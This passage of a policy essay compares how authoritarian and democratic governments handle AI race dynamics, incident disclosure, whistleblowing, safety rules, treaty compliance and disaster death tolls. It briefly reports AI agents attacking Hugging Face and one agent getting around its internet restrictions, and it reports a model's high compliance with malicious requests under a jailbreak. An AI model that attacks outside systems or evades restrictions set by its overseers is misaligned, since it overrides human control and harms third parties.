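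The formula for the frightened engineers can also be used to estimate how much a developer's silence tells us about whether it has had a serious incident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has had one. If it would disclose an incident 80% of the time, its silence reduces that chance to 17%. If it would disclose one only 10% of the time, silence reduces the chance only to 47%. Nobody outside DeepSeek or Moonshot knows how likely either company is to disclose an incident. They may also have had less to disclose because they ran fewer of the tests in which American models misbehaved, or monitored their agents less closely.

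The Chinese government may know about failures that haven't been made public. Since November 2025, it has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. If companies comply, officials in Beijing could know more about their developers' failures than officials in Washington know about theirs. But other laboratories and the people at risk might still hear nothing, as happened at Sverdlovsk.

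### Protecting the person who speaks up

Private companies can also punish bad news, in any kind of country. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. It stopped in May 2024, after journalists exposed the practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised were the reason.

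California has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally. But the protection doesn't cover going straight to a newspaper, and it applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might have to rely on weaker general laws.

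China rewards workers who report hazards in mines and factories, so an authoritarian government can encourage whistleblowing when it wants to catch careless managers. This helps much less when the government itself runs the dangerous project. An engineer at the Sverdlovsk laboratory could have reported the missing filter to his superiors, but once the spores had escaped, the officials above him were hiding the leak. Staff on a secret military AI project in the United States could end up in a similar position, although they could at least try telling a member of Congress from the other party.

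## Can a strong central authority stop the race to build AI first?

A developer that hears every warning may still continue if it expects a rival to build AI first. A government strong enough to merge its country's laboratories, or make them all slow down together, could remove that pressure at home. But it can't give orders to laboratories in other countries, and the government itself may not want to slow down.

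### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

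A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all *n* teams have settled on the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

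*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1.

With µ = 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) both settle on *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each team makes the best choice it can, given what the others are doing. But if they all agreed on complete safety, each would have the same chance of winning, with no chance of disaster.

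The result also depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak can only compete by taking more risks. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, narrowing the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%. The model only covers knowledge of who is ahead, so it doesn't justify hiding safety failures. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes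 it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

The technology matters too, because a larger µ means that skill counts for more relative to cutting corners. At µ = 2, two bitter enemies who know nothing about either side's capability would take every precaution. Nobody knows what µ is for AI, and a government can do little to change it.

People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Nobody in the game risked a real catastrophe, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to competition than about how much danger they would accept.

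### One project instead of many

If a government merged all the teams into one, nobody could gain by cutting corners, and the risk in the model would fall to zero. An authoritarian government might find it easier to force companies to merge, although democracies can run a single project too, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

The risk depends on *e* multiplied by *n*, so a rise in enmity can cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. Suppose two countries have two companies each, nobody knows anyone's capability, µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. Then *en* is 2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each government takes over its own country's companies, the number of teams falls to two. But if the governments fear each other twice as much as the companies did, *e* rises to 1, so *en* stays at 2 and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If enmity had stayed at 0.5, the same mergers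 would have reduced the risk to zero.

Governments probably fear losing the race more than companies do. Employees of a company that loses can work for the winner, but a government may expect its rival to use a very powerful AI against it. A dictator may also expect defeat abroad to lead to his overthrow at home, which would make *e* especially high for him. So central control could reduce the number of racers but make the remaining ones more desperate. It could also make one of them careless for reasons outside the model, such as a ruler's wish to announce a breakthrough by a certain date.

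A government could instead leave the companies separate and limit their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three competing labs, where a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three stand to gain. If they race, they take 18 months to go from an AI that can automate programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on capability research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

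The labs go faster than the common limit because they compete for commercial leadership and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to competition for leadership when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that risk is 25%. If just one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds them all.

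These figures, like those in Gan's study of a pause, are illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, not measurements. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. It doesn't require a dictator either, since a law, a treaty or an enforceable contract could bind all three labs. If one lab is abroad, neither a dictator nor a parliament acting alone can bind it.

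People who plan for central control recognise this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a division to track foreign rivals and prepare for stolen models and military threats. It also proposes a project to develop ways to verify international agreements.

Some advocates of racing think each country should go as fast as it can whatever the other does. Suppose each country gets 8 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Racing is then better whether the other country races (2 rather than 1) or holds back (10 rather than 8). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each country ends up with 2 when both could have had 8.

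*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, that racing adds serious risks, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the rival in the example can see what a country is doing and copies it nine times out of ten, racing is worth 2.8 on average and holding back is worth 7.3. So the disagreement is largely about whether a rival would notice restraint and match it. A race makes this less likely because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, it encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

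### What China requires

China has the stricter rules on releasing AI to the public. Since August 2023, the government has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 such services by March 2025.

The tests mainly check the content of a model's answers. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical standard, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at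 least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

A model could pass by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still help someone break into a power station's computers. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, a difference this large suggests that training a model to avoid politically sensitive answers doesn't make it hard to misuse.

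Censorship has given China a system for checking models before release, and officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities. They have shown signs of interest. In September 2025, a standards committee under the regulator issued a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers loss of human control over AI and its misuse for biological weapons. But the framework is guidance rather than law. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. This is a serious gap in a race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

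The Chinese government also wants AI to be widely used. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government has shown that it can stop companies and industries. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and in July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. It could presumably also stop a training run, but so far it has treated AI as an industry to promote.

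Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing extreme risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, independent reviewers gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D and Alibaba's cloud company a D−, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. But two American companies, xAI and Meta, scored about as low as the Chinese ones. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may underrate a company that does careful safety work without publishing it.

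### What the United States requires

In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027. Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI.

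The federal government has tried to weaken such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it.

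The administration did move towards testing before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an executive order in June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework in which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump postponed signing that version after the industry objected.

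On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord isn't a law, and it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

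Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. But in Gan's model, even requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe in a race only from 75% to about 54%. Under the common speed limit, the chance is 4%.

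Trump has refused to impose such a limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said "we have to be careful". After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also reports his remark that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader with this belief is close to the model's case of *e* = 1.

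### Developers that slowed down by themselves

The clearest acts of restraint in 2026 came from the companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

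These pauses show that a company can slow down without an order from the state. But they followed embarrassing failures, and each company chose how long to pause. Two weeks is less than 3% of the 18 months that racing labs take in Gan's model. A short pause to fix a fault may be well worthwhile, but it does little to slow the overall race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, though Meta had delayed one of its own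 models for safety reasons.

It makes sense that Anthropic adopted the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, because an evaluator takes away little of a company's lead, while slowing down alone could lose it the race. Anthropic's founders talk constantly about safety, but the company had already changed its policy for this reason. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

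Companies may also fear that agreeing to slow down together would break American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. A government could solve this by permitting the agreement or by setting the limit itself. A more active government would help here, whether or not voters could remove it from office.

### Is the difference due to the regime?

Comparing China with the United States gives little support to the idea that either authoritarian rule or democracy makes leaders more cautious about AI. The Chinese government checks AI services before they are released to the public, but it also promotes the industry energetically. The American president opposes strong limits, but two large states have passed safety laws and companies have paused voluntarily.

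Some of the contrast clearly comes from the type of regime. A government that had to tolerate criticism would not make developers test for calls to overthrow it. California and New York can pass laws that the national leader opposes, which a one-party state would be unlikely to let a province do. A federal democracy therefore has more places where someone can start to restrain AI development, but also more where someone can block that restraint.

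Other differences seem to follow from who is ahead. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Trump, who says the United States is leading "by a lot", has been warier of new limits. The country in second place has more to gain from slowing the leader and from talks that might loosen restrictions on its chip supply. Xi may be sincere, but his interests would change if Chinese companies took the lead. Being behind could also make China's developers less careful, as it did the players in the race experiment.

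Commercial pressure has softened the rules in both countries. In April 2023, the Chinese regulator published a draft that would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. Companies and experts objected that this was impossible, and the final version, published three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. The American review period shrank from 90 days to 30 after similar complaints. An authoritarian government doesn't need companies' votes or donations, but it still has a reason to soften rules for them because it wants what they produce.

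Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most EU members are democracies, so democracy doesn't explain why American federal rules are voluntary. Europe has less to lose from strict rules because few of the leading developers are based there. Three cases are too few to separate these influences, but commercial and technical position explains at least as much of the pattern as the type of regime does.

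Rivalry may even make democracies treat risk more as autocracies do. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that autocracies and armies judge a danger mainly by its effect on the state as a whole, while democracies also consider what individuals will tolerate. He suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths per million people a year. A 1% yearly chance of an AI killing everyone would average 10,000 deaths per million a year, a hundred times his limit.

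Khlaaf and Myers West argue that American companies use the supposed race with China to replace such limits with weaker ones of their own. Starr thought the public and its representatives should make that decision. Khlaaf and Myers West count warnings about existential risk among the excuses, because companies cite these warnings as a reason to get ahead of less careful rivals. Their criticism doesn't apply to the many people who take that risk seriously and want companies to slow down, but it does apply to anyone who treats a small lead over China as a sufficient reason to skip a safety test.

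### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

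After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts. Governments can't easily hold each other to an unwritten promise.

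The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and insisted that American labs must keep their lead.

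A warning channel and shared testing methods could prevent an accident from turning into a war and might gradually reduce enmity, but they don't limit how fast either side builds AI. Such a limit would require each side to believe that the other was keeping to it, and many Americans doubt that an authoritarian government would.

### Do autocracies keep their agreements?

The best reason for doubt is the Soviet Union's record on germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet government helped negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments that officially held its documents, while secretly expanding its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's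 former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme could produce anthrax and smallpox by the ton.

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk gave outsiders a clue in 1979, but the programme continued for another decade. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what he knew. Russia admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

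Dictatorship made the deception much easier. No newspaper could investigate Biopreparat, no opposition could ask about its budget, and its scientists could not freely leave the country. Rivalry also played a part. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed this was a lie. Alibek wrote that he thought so too until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no such programme. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might have corrected him earlier or exposed the Soviet programme.

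Democracies have also broken such promises, though the best-known American case was far smaller. President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons in 1970, but CIA staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. A Senate committee exposed this in public hearings in 1975.

The Soviet Union did keep another agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which had strict inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Leadership mattered as well as inspections, since Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted better relations with the West and Vladimir Putin did not.

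The record on nuclear weapons is similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements, which are meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when the breaches occurred. But dozens of other autocracies have accepted similar inspections without such a finding. Democratic South Korea also admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, which the board criticised but didn't declare a breach. Autocracy therefore seems to make serious cheating more likely, though most autocracies don't cheat in this way.

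Research on other kinds of agreement is more mixed. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that democracies were less likely to abandon their allies. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) concluded the opposite, partly because democratic governments change and new leaders may not value old promises. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) found that respect for the rule of law was a better guide than democracy to whether countries kept their promises not to restrict payments across their borders.

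A newly elected leader can abandon a predecessor's agreements. In 2018, Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran that Barack Obama's government had negotiated, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its terms. China could reasonably worry that the next American president would cancel an agreement on AI. When a country withdraws openly, the other side at least knows that it needs to respond, whereas the Soviet Union's rivals didn't know for years that there was anything to respond to.

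An agreement to slow down AI would be harder to check than one on missiles but probably easier than one on biological weapons. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and shows up in satellite photographs, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But a photograph can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or some way to monitor the chips, and both governments would worry about revealing secrets. Inspectors would also need to work fast, because the racing labs in Gan's model finish in a year and a half, and it took 14 years for a defector to reveal what Biopreparat was doing.

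## Which kinds of society have coped better with disasters?

No society has had to survive an AI that permanently escaped human control. But governments of every kind have faced famines, storms, epidemics and wars, and researchers have compared how many people died under each. These disasters are an imperfect guide to a catastrophe that could happen only once, because they all left survivors and most kinds happen often enough for governments to learn from the last one.

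### Famine

The best-known claim about regimes and disasters is the economist Amartya Sen's, in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. His main comparison is between India and China. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, and he says that famines disappeared once the country had multiparty elections and free newspapers. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but nearly 30 million people died there in the famine of 1958–61, and the government kept the policies that caused it in place for three years.

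Famine mainly kills people who are too poor to buy food, so a government can usually prevent it by giving them paid work. Sen argues that an elected government has to act because newspapers will report the hunger and the opposition will use it against the government. A dictator has less to fear. In autocracies where the ruler depends on a small circle of supporters, the death toll from a natural disaster has little effect on protest or on how long the ruler stays in office.

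Sen's evidence is a list of cases rather than a statistical test, so a lot depends on how people classify the cases. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe's government harassed journalists but the newspapers would still have reported a famine. The post argues that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the only sense that mattered for Sen's theory, though many people would disagree. If a country stops counting as a democracy whenever it has a famine, nothing can count against Sen's rule. The word "substantial" in the rule is also open to interpretation. Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) challenges Sen with the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. Officials counted at most a few thousand deaths from starvation. The true number was probably higher, but even a toll many times larger would be tiny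 compared with China's.

Sen's own work points to a more serious limit, which is that a free press pushed Indian governments to prevent sudden mass starvation but did not push them nearly as hard to deal with everyday malnutrition and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. Sen's mechanism should work well if AI causes a dramatic accident, but probably less well if people gradually hand over control to AI systems without any single event that a newspaper could report.

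### Storms, floods and earthquakes

Natural disasters are common enough for statistical comparison. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn 2005) compared yearly deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 764 fewer deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracy's contribution is harder to estimate because rich countries also tend to be democratic and well governed.

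One way around this problem is to follow the same countries over time. Across 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008, year-to-year changes in income and institutions affected the number of deaths only through the size and frequency of the floods. This doesn't rule out a slower effect, since a new government can't rebuild a country's dams and drains in a year.

Democracy may also help only when the government can do what voters ask. In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) argue that elections and a free press create demand for shelters and warning systems, while honest and competent officials supply them. They found that disasters affected fewer people in more democratic countries when institutions were good, but when institutions were poor, disasters seemed to affect more people in democracies than in authoritarian states. That second result could partly reflect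 fuller counts of victims in democracies, where a free press makes them harder to ignore.

Two earthquakes in early 2010 show how much a government's capacity to protect people matters. Haiti and Chile both had elected presidents. Chile's earthquake released about 500 times as much energy, but it killed about 525 people, while Haiti's killed at least 100,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Haiti's struck close to a crowded capital and much of Chile's was offshore. But Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades, and Haiti had almost none. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) finds that, across many countries, those with a larger public sector are better at preventing extreme events from doing harm, and that corruption makes countries more vulnerable.

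Very repressive governments don't always do badly. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) found that deaths were lower under the least and the most repressive governments than under those in between. Costa suggests that governments with a terrible human rights record may prepare better because they can't expect foreign help. Cuba, which evacuates huge numbers of people before hurricanes, fits this explanation, but Myanmar doesn't. Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people there in 2008, and the military government obstructed foreign aid for weeks. The most repressive governments are also the best able to hide deaths, so their reported death tolls may be too low.

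### COVID-19

In 2020, democracies reported much higher COVID-19 death tolls than autocracies, which made autocracies look better at fighting the disease. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compares the official figures with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what a country would normally expect, and finds that the gap basically reflected underreporting in autocracies. Excess mortality is harder to fake because, as the Cato Institute explains, officials would have to coordinate their lies across the many independent registers that record each death.

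China's response to Covid-19 is the most important case. The government traced infections, enforced quarantines and built hospitals within weeks, and it kept most of the population uninfected until vaccines existed. It then kept its strict lockdowns through most of 2022, long after other countries had relaxed theirs, and dropped them that December after protests in dozens of cities. China's official toll is equivalent to fewer than 10 deaths per 100,000 people. Maya Tudor, a political scientist at Oxford who has reviewed the research on what democracies achieve, cites an estimate of 185, based on excess mortality. The equivalent figures are 184 for Taiwan and 190 for South Korea, two democracies that avoided long national lockdowns. The Chinese estimate is very uncertain because the government published so little data about the final wave. If it is roughly right, the government controlled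 the virus better than almost any other for nearly three years, then lost that advantage by handling the end of its restrictions badly.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in The Lancet, compared how 177 countries fared with COVID-19 up to September 2021. The best predictors of infection rates included income per person and the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level. According to IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), democracy had no significant relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Neither did indices of pandemic preparedness, one of which had ranked the United States first in 2019.

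Countries with more trust did have fewer infections. The study's model implies about 40% fewer infections worldwide if every country had had at least as much trust between citizens as Denmark, and about 13% fewer if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. These estimates hold only if trust caused the difference, and trust may partly be a product of good government. Surveys of trust in government are also hard to interpret in a dictatorship, where people may hide their opinions. Still, it makes sense that people who trust each other would follow inconvenient rules without being policed. A commentary from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, added figures on excess deaths to the analysis. It confirmed the role of trust but found a larger role for state capacity than the original study had.

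### Did strict norms save lives?

Michele Gelfand and her colleagues applied their measure of tightness to the pandemic in *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021). They compared 57 countries up to October 2020, adjusting for wealth, inequality, age and several other differences. Their model predicted 183 deaths per million people in very loose cultures and 21 in very tight ones. They think people in tight cultures cooperated faster because they were used to following rules and expected others to do the same.

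This is one of the largest effects in the literature, and it favours the more conformist society. But the study relied mainly on official figures and ended before the worst of the pandemic in many countries. India is one of the tightest countries in Gelfand's original survey, with a score of 11.0. In the spring of 2021, the Delta variant overwhelmed its hospitals. The World Health Organization later estimated that India had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a higher rate than it estimated for the much looser United States. The Indian government disputes the estimate. New Zealand, which scored 3.9, had almost no Covid deaths in those two years. It was an island country with a competent government and a popular plan, so its people could cooperate without having strict social norms in general.

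In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), Peter Peregrine compared how 33 ancient societies came through catastrophic climate events, to test whether strict norms or broad political participation made them more resilient. The evidence supported participation. The sample is small, and it is difficult to judge from ruins how strictly people followed norms, but the result at least suggests that the advantage tight cultures had in 2020 may not apply to disasters in general.

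### War

War affects *s*, the chance that humanity survives until advanced AI exists. Established democracies rarely or never fight each other. Tudor reports that no democracy has declared war on another since the Second World War, though scholars dispute particular cases. A hidden factor, such as shared interests, could explain this pattern. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated how strong such a factor would have to be, and concluded that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust to hidden factors as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

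Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found part of the explanation in an experiment. They asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support a military strike on an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was between a fifth and two-fifths lower when people were told the country was a democracy.

But democracies fight other kinds of government at least as often as autocracies do, and some scholars think more often. The peace therefore depends on both sides being democracies. If half of all countries are democracies, only about a quarter of pairs of countries are both democracies. China and Russia are not democracies, so this finding offers little reassurance about a war between the United States and either of them, and those are the wars most likely to involve large nuclear arsenals.

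Autocracies also differ in how often they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks found that civilian regimes whose officials can punish the leader start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while personal dictators and military governments start more. A party leadership that can remove its chief is therefore probably safer for everyone else than a ruler nobody can restrain. Changing regimes can also be dangerous. Tudor notes that ethnic civil wars are much more likely around a new democracy's first two elections, so a sudden spread of democracy would not necessarily make the next few years more peaceful.

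### Should a democracy suspend itself in an emergency?

Some people think a severe enough danger would justify authoritarian rule even if democracies do better on average. The scientist James Lovelock said climate change might make it necessary "to put democracy on hold for a while". In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that a government's most basic duty is to keep its people alive, and that a government that fails to do so loses its claim to rule, even if it was fairly elected. During the pandemic, many people accepted limits on their movement that they would have rejected in normal times. Mittiga concludes that if respecting ordinary rights proves incompatible with preventing a climate catastrophe, legitimate government may have to become more authoritarian.

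Mittiga's conclusion requires only that a case could arise in which rights and elections stand in the way of survival, not that autocracies are generally better at climate policy. His supporters can take some encouragement from China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2024, although it also emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. Anyone who accepts his argument about climate change, which would probably leave most of humanity alive, should find it stronger when applied to a danger that might kill everyone.

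Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reply that Mittiga's own footnote cites four articles showing that democracies do more about climate change than authoritarian states. They also question how the right person would gain power. The activists who want a climate dictator disagree about what he should do, and even if they could install the one they wanted, his rivals would immediately try to replace him. Both sides would have more reason to fight than in a democracy, because the loser may face prison or death and can't just wait for the next election.

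Lazar and Wallace also argue that, legally, emergency powers are for dangers that are sudden and temporary, when a parliament has no time to pass a law. Climate change is urgent, but it will last for generations, and there is time to legislate. They argue that people who call for emergency powers anyway really believe that democracies are unwilling to act, rather than unable to. Using emergency powers to get around the voters also makes such powers seem normal. In the early 1930s, German governments repeatedly ruled through the president's emergency decrees because parliament was deadlocked, which made it easier for Hitler to do the same after the Reichstag fire of February 1933.

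The authoritarian state might also fail at the task. Lazar and Wallace describe Chinese officials who turned off air-pollution monitors when readings rose, or moved them to cleaner places. By contrast, British Columbia eventually changed its system after protests by the Tsilhqot'in Nation, whose local knowledge the government had ignored during the wildfires of 2015. Under the new system, different authorities plan for fires together in advance, though Lazar and Wallace admit that it is untested.

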